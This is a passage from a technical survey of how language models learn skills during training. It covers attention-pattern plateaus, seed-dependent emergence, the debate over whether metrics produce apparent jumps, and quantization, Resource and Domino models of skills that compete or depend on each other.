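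At the jump, several attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to recognizable patterns, such as attending to the previous token. To test whether these patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of some of its heads with those from the checkpoint after it. Everything else, including the information the heads moved, still came from the earlier weights. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the gain.

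The earlier model could do the task once its heads attended to the right places, so it must already have contained most of the other computations the task needed. This is causal evidence that the attention patterns were the bottleneck, although the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large result more likely. Still, in Pythia-410M, the sets of 16 heads chosen for different examples of string repetition overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets.

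Those examples did not all become solvable at the same time, even within one run, so accuracy averaged over many examples would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them. The researchers suspect that a model learns how to copy and when to copy at different times.

They then studied artificial tasks in which the right attention pattern is known. In one, the model receives 16 random bits, and each output bit depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. Attending to only two of the three doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. The loss fell in steps, one output bit at a time, as attention heads learned to attend to the right positions. When the researchers pushed the heads towards those positions from the start, the model learned the task almost at once.

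Longer inputs made the search harder. In a second task, each new cell in a row depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, though the rule was no more complicated than for shorter rows. When the researchers again pushed the model's attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

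More attention heads also helped in both tasks. The researchers hypothesize that each head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one soon. That would explain the role of chance and the advantage of larger models. It is not yet known whether the hypothesis holds for harder skills, since the tasks are elementary and the largest of these Pythia models has 410 million weights.

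### A plateau before facts are learned

Attention can also hold back the learning of facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on new wordings, so a model could not succeed by reciting sentences it had seen.

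Learning had three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was overall, for example which cities were frequent birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the best level it could reach without knowing anything about individuals. Finally, it began to connect people with their attributes, and its accuracy rose gradually. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

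During the plateau, the model was building the attention patterns needed for recall. Attention from the answer position to the name rose throughout this period, although performance did not improve. To predict a birthplace, the model has to move information about the person from the name to the position where the answer begins. Until it can do this, the error signal from the birthplace is too weak at the name to adjust what the model stores about the person.

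The researchers tested this explanation by training new models with attention patterns taken from a reference model at different stages of its training. Models given patterns from after the plateau learned without a plateau. Models given patterns from the first 1,000 steps learned more slowly than those given patterns from an untrained model, probably because the early patterns put more attention on words like "born" than on the name.

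Repeated exposure to each person seems to matter largely because it helps to build the attention patterns. The near-proportional length of the plateau also fits another explanation, that a model must simply see each person several times before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. But the models with supplied attention learned without a plateau, even though they had no extra data.

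As soon as the models learned facts about people in the data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen. The worse prediction for "Mrs Potter" is similar, because in both cases a new mechanism operates where it does not apply.

The plateau shows that a visible change can lag behind the internal one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that the two need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. Internal changes may therefore warn of a coming skill, a possibility discussed in the section on forecasting.

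### Why some runs succeed and others fail

If chance affects when a skill appears, it may also affect whether the skill appears before training ends. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their random seeds. One task was adding 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits. With 200 seeds at each model size, the runs at many sizes split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few in between.

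Training only one model per size makes such results easy to misread. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. Single runs might well give failure, failure and success, as if only the largest model could learn the skill. In the addition experiments, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range.

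Models still had to reach a minimum size to succeed. No one-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly when depth increased from two layers to three. But most runs succeeded only at sizes above this minimum.

Training large language models hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers partly reset existing ones instead. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the last attention layer and the readout with random values, and retrained each model from 80 such starts. The data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When 10% of the data was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Every run of the larger model was around 25% or above.

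The skill that separates these groups is modest. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model didn't answer in the required form. Because the experiment mainly measures whether models learn the test's format, and its runs share nearly all their starting weights, it can't show how much independent pretraining runs of large models would differ.

A third experiment shows that a failed run can learn the wrong rule, rather than just being late to learn the right one. The researchers trained small models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences that separated the two, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the word-order rule. The three-layer models' scores formed a single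 group, mostly around 70%.

Some skills depend less on the seed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports the number of training updates before induction heads emerged, using three seeds for each of six settings. The standard deviation across seeds was only about 2% to 16%, after conversion from the study's logarithmic scale. Repetition is common in text, so training may strongly reward using it from early on in every run.

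This variation is compatible with the broadly stable order described in the previous section, because one skill can arrive early in one run and late in another while copying still tends to come before arithmetic. But the runs differ in more than timing. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared next-token predictions between seeds. The predictions quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. They later slowly converged again, except in the smaller models.

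### Are the jumps produced by the metric?

The best-known objection to the claim that skills arrive suddenly is that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger, and the argument applies equally to checkpoints of one model.

Take a sum with a five-digit answer that counts only if every digit is right. If errors on different digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power:

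| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 3% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |

If answers counted only when every digit was right, a model whose accuracy per digit improved steadily would seem to learn almost nothing for a long time and then learn quickly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the objection to such all-or-nothing scores is mainly that they make progress harder to predict than continuous scores do. The objection doesn't rule out using all-or-nothing scores, which are often what users care about.

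The choice of metric explains some sudden jumps. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues removed the signs of sudden improvement for three tasks in one family of models by changing the metric, and produced artificial jumps in image networks the same way. But the survey describes their criterion for calling a result emergent as debatable, and other jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart by the probability of the correct option and by the squared error of the probabilities. Both measures still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

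Probability is continuous, but it can also exaggerate a jump. It equals e raised to the power of minus the loss, so if the loss on an answer falls steadily from 6 to 0, the probability is only 0.05 when the loss reaches 3 and 0.37 when it reaches 1. The probability curves of Baherwani and colleagues therefore don't completely answer the objection. Still, a rise from 0.05 to 0.6 between neighboring checkpoints would require the loss to fall by 2.5 in that interval, much faster than if it fell steadily over the whole run. Their replacement of attention patterns is also evidence of a real internal change, regardless of the score used.

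Differences between seeds offer another way to test whether scoring alone produces the jumps. If it does, runs of the same size should form one group once the score is continuous. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with loss, which is continuous. For addition, they used the highest loss on any token of the answer, because every token must be right. The runs still formed two groups, as they did for MMLU and for forming questions, but the models' training loss formed only one. These results count against the metric explanation in its general form. They also count against the view that a skill becomes available at one fixed size, since the odds of success changed gradually with size.

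A continuous score alone cannot show what a model has learned. Models do fall into two groups on MMLU, but the groups differ mainly in whether the model can answer in the right format. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, including varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. The evidence is strongest for induction heads, one of the few skills for which the gain appears in the loss itself, the mechanism is known, and changing the mechanism moves or removes the gain.

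## Models in which common skills are learned first

How fast the average loss falls depends on when the model learns each skill and how often that skill helps. The fall is close to a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in a model's size or training data shrinks the avoidable part of the loss by a roughly constant factor. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, attribute this pattern to differences in how often skills are useful. In their theory, models learn common skills first, and progress slows because each further skill helps on fewer tokens.

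### From frequencies to a loss curve

Michaud and colleagues assume that a model's knowledge consists of quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks, and that it acquires them from most to least common. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The *k*-th most common quantum then helps on a share of tokens equal to

*p*ₖ = 1 / (ζ(α+1) · *k*ᵅ⁺¹).

The constant α sets how quickly the frequencies drop. The factor ζ(α+1), the sum of 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹ over all *k*, makes the shares add up to 1, so each token depends on exactly one quantum.

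Suppose the loss on a token is *b* while its quantum is missing and *a* once the model has it. A model with the *n* most common quanta then has an average loss of

L = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing. For large *n* an integral approximates it well:

*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + … ≈ 1 / (α ζ(α+1) · *n*ᵅ).

With α = 1, the three most common skills, or quanta, cover 61%, 15% and 7% of tokens. Learning the 10 most common quanta leaves 5.8% of tokens uncovered, and learning the 100 most common leaves 0.6%, so learning ten times as many quanta cuts the uncovered share to about a tenth.

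Michaud and colleagues turn this into a curve over time by assuming that the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. With α = 1, the second quantum takes four times as long as the first, and the tenth takes 100 times as long. The number of quanta learned therefore grows as the square root of time, and the remainder falls as the inverse square root. For other values of α, the remainder falls as time to the power −α/(α+1). The same exponent applies to dataset size if each quantum needs a fixed number of examples. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of weights, the exponent for model size is −α.

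Real language models seem to have a much smaller α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across Pythia models of different sizes. At that value, 78% of the remainder is left after 10 quanta and 65% after 100, and a model must learn about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve it. If the theory is right, large models keep improving mostly by learning huge numbers of rare skills.

Minniti and colleagues suggest that skill frequencies follow a power law because broad skills, such as recognizing a noun phrase, support a growing number of specialized ones. If each level of specialization has ten times as many skills as the one before, and each skill is used a twentieth as often, then each level accounts for half as much use as the last. This gives a power law with α of about 0.3. Their argument needs only a fixed relation between the rate at which the number of skills grows and the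 rate at which the use of each skill falls, but nobody has counted the levels in ordinary text.

### Multitask sparse parity

To check that the proposed mechanism can produce a power law, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with known skills and frequencies. The network reads a string of bits in two parts. The control bits contain a single 1, and its position indicates which subtask to do. Each subtask has a fixed set of positions among the remaining bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of 1s. Here is a miniature version with three subtasks:

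| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101101 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 101101 | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 101101 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The network receives the bits and the correct answer, but not the three positions that determine it. Finding only two of them doesn't help it predict the answer, as in Baherwani and colleagues' parity task. The full version had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, so there were 161,700 possible sets of three positions for each subtask. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

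Minniti and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 64 artificial tasks. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop for a single task.

The theory predicted the speed of improvement less well. For α = 0.4, the loss should fall with an exponent of 0.29 over training, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45. One reason is that learning time grew as 1/*p* to the power 0.81, not 1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. Correcting for this raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably explains some of the remaining gap, since there were only 500 and the theory assumes an endless tail of rarer skills.

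### Why each skill follows an S-shaped curve

Michaud and colleagues assumed the relation between frequency and learning time. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it from gradient descent on a simplified network. The network's output is

*f* = *a*₁*b*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂*g*₂ + …,

where *g*ₖ is +1 or −1, according to the parity, on inputs from subtask *k* and 0 on all others. The parities are thus built in, and the network only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill *k* is *R*ₖ = *a*ₖ*b*ₖ, and its target value is *S*. Since only one *g*ₖ is nonzero for any input, the loss separates into one term per skill:

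L = ½ Σ *p*ₖ(*S* − *R*ₖ)².

Gradient descent with learning rate η changes *a*ₖ at the rate η*p*ₖ*b*ₖ(*S* − *R*ₖ), and *b*ₖ at the same rate with *a*ₖ in place of *b*ₖ. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and

d*R*ₖ/d*t* = 2η*p*ₖ*R*ₖ(*S* − *R*ₖ).

The strength grows slowly at the start because *R*ₖ is small, and slowly at the end because the error *S* − *R*ₖ is small. It grows fastest halfway. Singh and colleagues' model of induction heads has a plateau for the same reason, with a product of three quantities instead of two. The exact solution is

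*R*ₖ(*t*) = *S* / (1 + (*S*/*R*ₖ(0) − 1) exp(−2η*p*ₖ*St*)).

Time appears in this formula only as *p*ₖ*t*, so a skill that is a quarter as common follows the same curve four times as slowly. In the following example, both skills start at 1% of full strength, and time is in units of 1/(2η*p*₁*S*):

| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common skill | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
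| Skill a quarter as common | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

The common skill is almost fully learned before the rarer one starts to improve. Nam and colleagues call this stage-like training, and it resembles quanta switching on one by one. Among rarer skills, the stages overlap. With α = 1 and the same starting strength, the tenth skill climbs from 5% to 95% between times 165 and 754, and the eleventh reaches 5% at time 200. The average loss can therefore follow a power law even if skills aren't learned one at a time.

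### Calibrating on one skill and predicting five

A real network has no built-in parities and has to find the right positions. Nam and colleagues allow for this extra work with one constant for each resource. They trained two-layer networks on a single parity skill and chose the constants that fitted best:

- For training time, learning is 22 times slower than in the simplified network.
- For data, a skill needs 800 of its own examples.
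- For size, a skill needs four hidden neurons.

They then predicted how networks would learn five skills with α = 0.6, without refitting. Under the data rule, the most common skill should be fully learned after about 1,350 training examples in total, and the least common after about 17,700. Under the size rule, a network with ten hidden neurons should learn two skills completely and half of a third skill.

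For all three resources, the predictions matched the order and the approximate points at which the skills appeared. Over time, each skill started to improve when predicted but took longer than predicted to learn fully, because several neurons contributed to it and some learned slowly. With more data, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted. The formula gives a skill 29% of its full strength at 400 examples, but the real networks learned less from so few examples, perhaps because they treated rare examples as noise. The results for network size varied most between runs, because some networks used their neurons for a rare skill and failed to learn a more common one.

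Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The time at which the *k*-th skill reached 5% of full strength grew as *k* to the power 1.9, as the equations imply. This is good evidence for the effect of frequency when all skills are equally hard, but not when they differ in difficulty, because a single measured constant represents the difficulty of every skill.

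The equations also give a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and longer training. The best training time is just long enough to learn the rarest skill that the network has room for. Network size should then grow as compute to the power 1/(α+2), and training time as compute to the power (α+1)/(α+2). With Pythia's α of 0.083, these exponents are 0.48 and 0.52, close to the Chinchilla rule, an empirical finding from 2022 that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

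### Looking for quanta in language models

For ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which skills are needed or how often, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of quanta in the losses of Pythia models on about ten million individual tokens. They compared fully trained models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), so the results show how losses change with model size, not during a single training run.

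On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, which would make those tokens polygenic, or dependent on several quanta. The study had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance differences between runs.

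Minniti and colleagues created a polygenic case with a known explanation. The answer to each of their composed tasks is 0 if two parities are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The first parity is used only in that task, and the second is shared with other tasks. A network that has learned only the first parity can predict the answer when that parity is 0 but can do no better than chance when it is 1, so its average loss should be half a bit. On one such task, the loss levelled off near half a bit, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

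Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find groups of tokens that rely on the same quantum. The gradient for a token lists how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90%, measured the angles between all pairs of gradients, and used these to cluster the tokens into 400 groups.

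Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. In most groups, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognizable reason. For instance, one group from a model trained on children's stories contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later".

The sizes of the groups offered a rough test of the power law. The theory predicts that when the groups are ranked by size, size falls as rank to the power −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But when they applied the method to multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. An error that large would make the Pythia result compatible with any α up to about 0.5. The sample also left out difficult tokens and many that the model could predict by copying from earlier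 in the text, so the group sizes are a poor guide to how often skills are used in ordinary text.

The theory also predicts how fast the loss falls during training. An α of 0.083 implies an exponent of 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06 in Pythia. As predicted, the exponent is smaller for training time than for model size. But the loss fell more slowly than predicted in Pythia and faster in the parity experiment, so a single correction to the relation between frequency and learning time wouldn't fix both predictions.

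### Problems with quanta

The gradient method works on tokens that a model already predicts well, so it can find some of the quanta the model has learned but not those it will learn next. Minniti and colleagues tried a newer method on a transformer that turns numerals into English number names. It recovers candidate quanta from a series of checkpoints, but it also needs a run in which the learning has already happened. Until someone can identify a quantum and estimate its frequency before a model learns it, the theory can predict the shape of the average loss but not when a particular skill will emerge.

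Some of the groups are also hard to interpret, and it is unclear what counts as a single quantum. For example, the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B follow hundreds of crude, overlapping rules. A quantum could be one of these rules or the whole skill of subtraction.

The distinction between monogenic and polygenic tokens makes the theory hard to refute. A sudden drop in loss fits one quantum and a gradual fall fits many, so no single loss curve could contradict it. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete units, and they allow that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Nam and colleagues' equations, for example, produce the same power laws from skills that grow continuously.

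Both theories also treat skills as independent, so learning one neither helps nor hinders learning another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with one in which networks learn skills in sequence, like falling dominoes. The next section discusses interactions between skills.

### Competence at combinations of skills

Understanding a sentence usually takes several skills at once, but the derivation of the quantization model leaves this out. Arora and Goyal (2023) start from this fact in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They imagine a corpus of short texts, each requiring *k* skills drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands each text. For example, the question after "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" might be who feared violence.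 Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on texts that require it, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

The link to training loss depends on Arora and Goyal's assumption that the loss on the questions closely tracks what they call excess loss, which is the training loss minus the unavoidable part. Some loss is unavoidable because writers could have continued a text in several ways. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 on a question that any human reader could answer, so all of that loss is excess.

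Suppose the average question loss is 0.05 per text. Arora and Goyal count a text as a failure if its loss is at least 0.5, so at most 10% of texts can be failures. If the failures were spread evenly, every skill would have a failure rate of about 10%. But they could also be concentrated on certain skills, and the theory doesn't specify where they fall. Because skills are assigned to texts at random, even the worst set of failures can give only a limited number of skills a high failure rate. With eight skills per text, their theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have failure rates no higher than about 31%. With 16 skills per text, the limit drops to about 24%. Texts that use more skills should therefore teach skills more effectively, provided that the loss falls as fast on those texts as on simpler ones.

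The same argument applies to combinations of skills. If the loss is halved to 0.025 per text and the texts are joined in random pairs, the average loss per pair is 0.05, so at most 10% of the pairs are failures. Each pair of texts requires 16 skills, which can be viewed as eight random pairs of skills, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs of skills. By the empirical scaling laws, a tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the excess loss, so one such increase extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, and a second extends it to groups of four.

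Ten thousand skills can form about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four. No training corpus could contain more than a small share of those groups of four, so a model that is competent at a tenth of them must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen. The result is a lower limit on competence, and it assumes that skills are assigned to texts at random. Real texts don't meet this assumption, because one that requires algebra is more likely to require geometry than knowledge of wine.

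Arora and Goyal take the fall in loss as given. Their theory relates a given loss to a level of competence, but it has no update rule, so it can't be used to predict the order in which a model learns particular skills or how long each one takes. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, add a simple learning process to a similar picture. A model learns a concept from a text if it has already learned all the other concepts in that text. Suppose one text involves only concept A, another involves A and B, and a third involves B and C. The model learns A, then B, then C, but without the first text it would learn none of them. Nayak and Varshney derive the Chinchilla rule, which Arora and Goyal had assumed, from this process. The process gives an order of learning, but its rounds do not correspond to any number of training steps.

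## Models in which skills compete or depend on each other

In the quantization model, skills are independent, so a skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes an experiment in which a small network trained on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, took only about twice as long to learn the rarer one. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task only when it had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect and explain it with models that drop the assumption of independence. In these models, skills compete, so progress on one slows progress on another. A skill can also depend on others that the network has to learn first.

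### How the stronger skill decides the direction

The Geometry model is a simplified training problem that can produce the Domino effect. Each skill *i* has a direction *t*ᵢ in weight space, and its level is the distance that the weights have moved along it:

*s*ᵢ = (θ − θ₀) · *t*ᵢ.

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights and θ the current list. A skill starts at 0 and is complete at 1. If *p*ᵢ is its frequency, the loss is

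L = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)².

The directions for different skills are at right angles, so moving the weights along one doesn't change the other skills, even though each direction involves nearly all the weights.

Under plain gradient descent, these skills don't compete. The unlearned part of a skill, *u*ᵢ = 1 − *s*ᵢ, shrinks at a rate proportional to *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, whatever happens to the others. If two skills have frequencies *p*ᵢ of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer one takes nine times as long to learn.

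Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Sign descent is a simpler optimizer similar to Adam. It moves every weight the same distance at every step, and the sign of the weight's gradient determines the direction. Both skills contribute to each weight's gradient, and where their contributions have opposite signs, the larger one determines which way the weight moves. If the skills have random directions and frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the common skill makes the larger contribution to 93% of the weights. As a result, about 96% of the weights start by moving in the direction that helps the common skill, while about 54% start by moving in the direction that helps the rare skill, which is barely better than chance.

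As the common skill nears completion, its contribution to the gradient shrinks towards zero, and the rare skill determines more and more of the signs. The steps are still as long as they were at the start, so the rare skill can now improve about as fast as the common one did. Under plain gradient descent, the steps would have shrunk along with the gradient.

In simulations with 1,000 weights, the ratio of the two learning times leveled off at two under sign descent, however rare the second skill was. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio grew in proportion to the difference in frequency. Under Adam, the ratio fell in between. This complicates using the model to explain the parity experiment that prompted it, because that experiment used Adam.

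The fact that skills are learned one after another also doesn't show that they compete. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyzes two-layer networks that start from very small weights and learn features one at a time, even under an idealized form of plain gradient descent. In the equations of Nam and colleagues, a rare skill likewise stays near zero until a common one is almost fully learned. But a skill that is a tenth as common still takes ten times as long to learn in those equations, so the short delay in the Domino effect is the part that needs a new explanation.

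Better evidence comes from changing which weights the skills share. *Physics of Skill Learning* minimized a loss with four terms, each a tenth as important as the one before. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each term had its own weight, but one after another when each term depended on a mixture of all four weights. The paper also used Adam to train networks to square two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, the second square took at least twice as long to learn as the first. With the network split into two separate halves, one for each number, the learning times were about equal in most runs.

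### The Resource model

The Resource model describes the same competition without following individual weights. It tracks only the unlearned part of each skill:

d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = −η*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *N*₀).

The product *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ measures the strength of a skill's gradient, and the fraction is that skill's share of a fixed total amount of movement. The constant η sets the overall speed. *N*₀ represents wasted movement, which improves no skill, for instance because the gradients are noisy.

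Dividing each equation by *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ leaves the same right-hand side for every skill. It follows that *u*ᵢ raised to the power 1/*p*ᵢ is equal for all skills at every moment. If *C* is this common value, which falls from 1 towards 0, then *u*ᵢ = *C* to the power *p*ᵢ, and the time needed to reach a given *C* is

*t* = [Σ(1 − *C*^*p*ᵢ) − *N*₀ ln *C*] / η.

The sum is the total amount of skill learned so far. Without waste, the shares add up to 1 and this total grows at a constant rate.

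With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 again, no waste and η = 1, *C* is 0.006 and the rare skill is 40% learned when the common skill is 99% learned. The two skill levels add up to 0.99 + 0.40, so the time is 1.39. When the rare skill reaches 99%, the common one is complete and the time is 1.99. The rare skill takes 1.4 times as long as the common one, compared with nine times under plain gradient descent. Its rate also rises as expected, from 0.1 at the start to about 0.87 when the common skill reaches 99%.

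Waste removes this advantage:

| Waste, *N*₀ | Time to 99%, common skill | Time to 99%, rare skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.99 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.44 | 2.45 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 6.60 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.51 | 48.04 | 7.4 |

Waste affects the rare skill more because that skill's gradient is weak, so waste makes up much of the movement once the common skill has been learned. If *N*₀ is very large, the denominator hardly changes during training and the ratio returns to nine. The model therefore covers cases from strong competition to independent learning.

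The relation between the *u*ᵢ is a poor test of the model, because it also holds under plain gradient descent, where the rare skill is likewise 40% learned when the common one reaches 99%. Competition changes how quickly the skills are learned but not this relation. The researchers found that learning curves in the Geometry model approximately obey the relation, but this is little evidence of whether the skills were competing.

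The timing is more informative, although it depends on *N*₀, which the researchers chose to match each simulation. Higher learning rates, noisier gradients and smaller batches required a larger *N*₀. Changing the number of skills or their frequencies did not, so a fitted value can at least be reused on new data. But these checks compare one simplified model with another, so they don't establish what *N*₀ would be for a language model.

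### The Domino model and the speed of improvement

If there is no waste and each skill is far more common than the next, the Resource model reduces to the Domino model. The most common skill uses almost the whole supply until it is complete, then the next one does, and so on. Each skill takes time *t*₀ = 1/η, so the *n*-th skill is complete at *nt*₀. Frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01 come close to this limit, with the rare skill only 4.5% learned when the common one reaches 99%, and taking 1.9 times as long.

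Unlike in the Domino model, the time to learn a skill in the quantization model is proportional to 1/*p*ₙ. With the Domino model's learning times, the reducible loss falls as time to the power −α rather than −α/(α+1), so training is more efficient.

Earlier measurements don't clearly favor either model. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, the loss fell faster than the quantization model predicts, and the Domino model's exponent of 0.40 is closer to the measured 0.45. Pythia's loss fell more slowly than the quantization model predicts. The Domino model predicts an even faster fall, so it fits slightly worse. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports parity experiments with several settings of Adam, in which the exponents from the best settings tended to fall between the two predictions.

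The assumption of widely separated frequencies is certainly wrong for ordinary text if Pythia's α is even roughly right. At α = 0.083, the tenth most common skill is only 11% more common than the eleventh, so the two would improve almost together. A strict sequence is plausible for at most a few skills with very different frequencies.

### Skills that build on other skills

A network may also learn skills in sequence because one depends on others. In another experiment from the same study, a network learned three parities of a string of 32 bits: one of bits 1 and 2, one of bits 3 and 4, and one of all four. The third began to improve as soon as the network had learned the other two. Competition could also explain this order, because a parity of four bits gives a weaker gradient at the start than a parity of two. To test this, the researchers replaced the third task with a parity of bits 5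 to 8, which is just as hard but unrelated to the other two. The network took much longer to learn it, so it must have been using the two smaller parities to learn the original third task.

To represent this, they multiplied the third skill's learning rate by

(1 − *u*₁)^γ (1 − *u*₂)^γ,

which is 0 while either prerequisite is completely unlearned and 1 when both are complete. The value they give for γ, 0.01, may be a misprint. With it, the factor is already 0.91 when both prerequisites are 1% learned, so it would hardly delay the third skill. For the unrelated parity, they had to raise the task's frequency in the equations from 0.0045 to 0.08 partway through to match the real curve. The equations can describe these runs, but here they didn't predict them.

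Minniti and colleagues put dependence at the center of their theory. Their rule, introduced in the first section, ranks the quanta whose prerequisites are in place by the ratio of demand to conditional complexity. The ratio follows from a short argument about plain gradient descent. Suppose the weights must move a distance *d* to build a quantum, that a share *p* of examples need it, and that each of these examples pushes the weights the right way with average strength *s*. One training step then covers a distance of η*ps*, and the time needed is

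*T* = *d* / (η*ps*).

Demand is *p*, and conditional complexity is *d*/*s*, where *d* is the distance and *s* is the strength of the push. Learning one quantum can make another easier to learn by reducing *d* or increasing *s*. For example, computing *x*⁸ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times.

No other quantum's gradient appears in this formula, so the theory includes dependence but not competition. The Resource model can include both, but only if someone supplies the dependencies.

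### Parents and children

To test the rule, Minniti and colleagues used parity tasks arranged in a hierarchy. Each task has its own pair of bits. The answer to a parent task is the parity of its pair. The answer to a child task is 0 if the parity of its own pair and the parent's answer are both 1, and 1 otherwise. As in multitask sparse parity, the network has to find the relevant bits itself. It also isn't told which tasks are related.

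When tasks had no parents or children, their frequency mostly determined the order in which the network learned them. The correlation of −0.80 mentioned earlier comes from a single run. In four further runs, with new seeds or reassigned frequencies, it was between −0.63 and −0.77. Even tasks of the same formal difficulty evidently differ in how easily a given network learns them.

These runs can't show whether the tasks competed, because the task frequencies were proportional to 1/rank. For that distribution, the quantization model and the Domino model both predict that learning time grows in proportion to rank.

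With parents and children, the order depended on the data. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only how often the child tasks appeared:

| Child's frequency relative to its parent's | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

This fits the rule. A child task is easier to learn once the network knows the parent, but if the child is common enough, its higher demand outweighs the extra difficulty of learning it without the parent. A similar trade-off could explain why some composite tasks emerged before their parts in the language models that Liu and colleagues studied.

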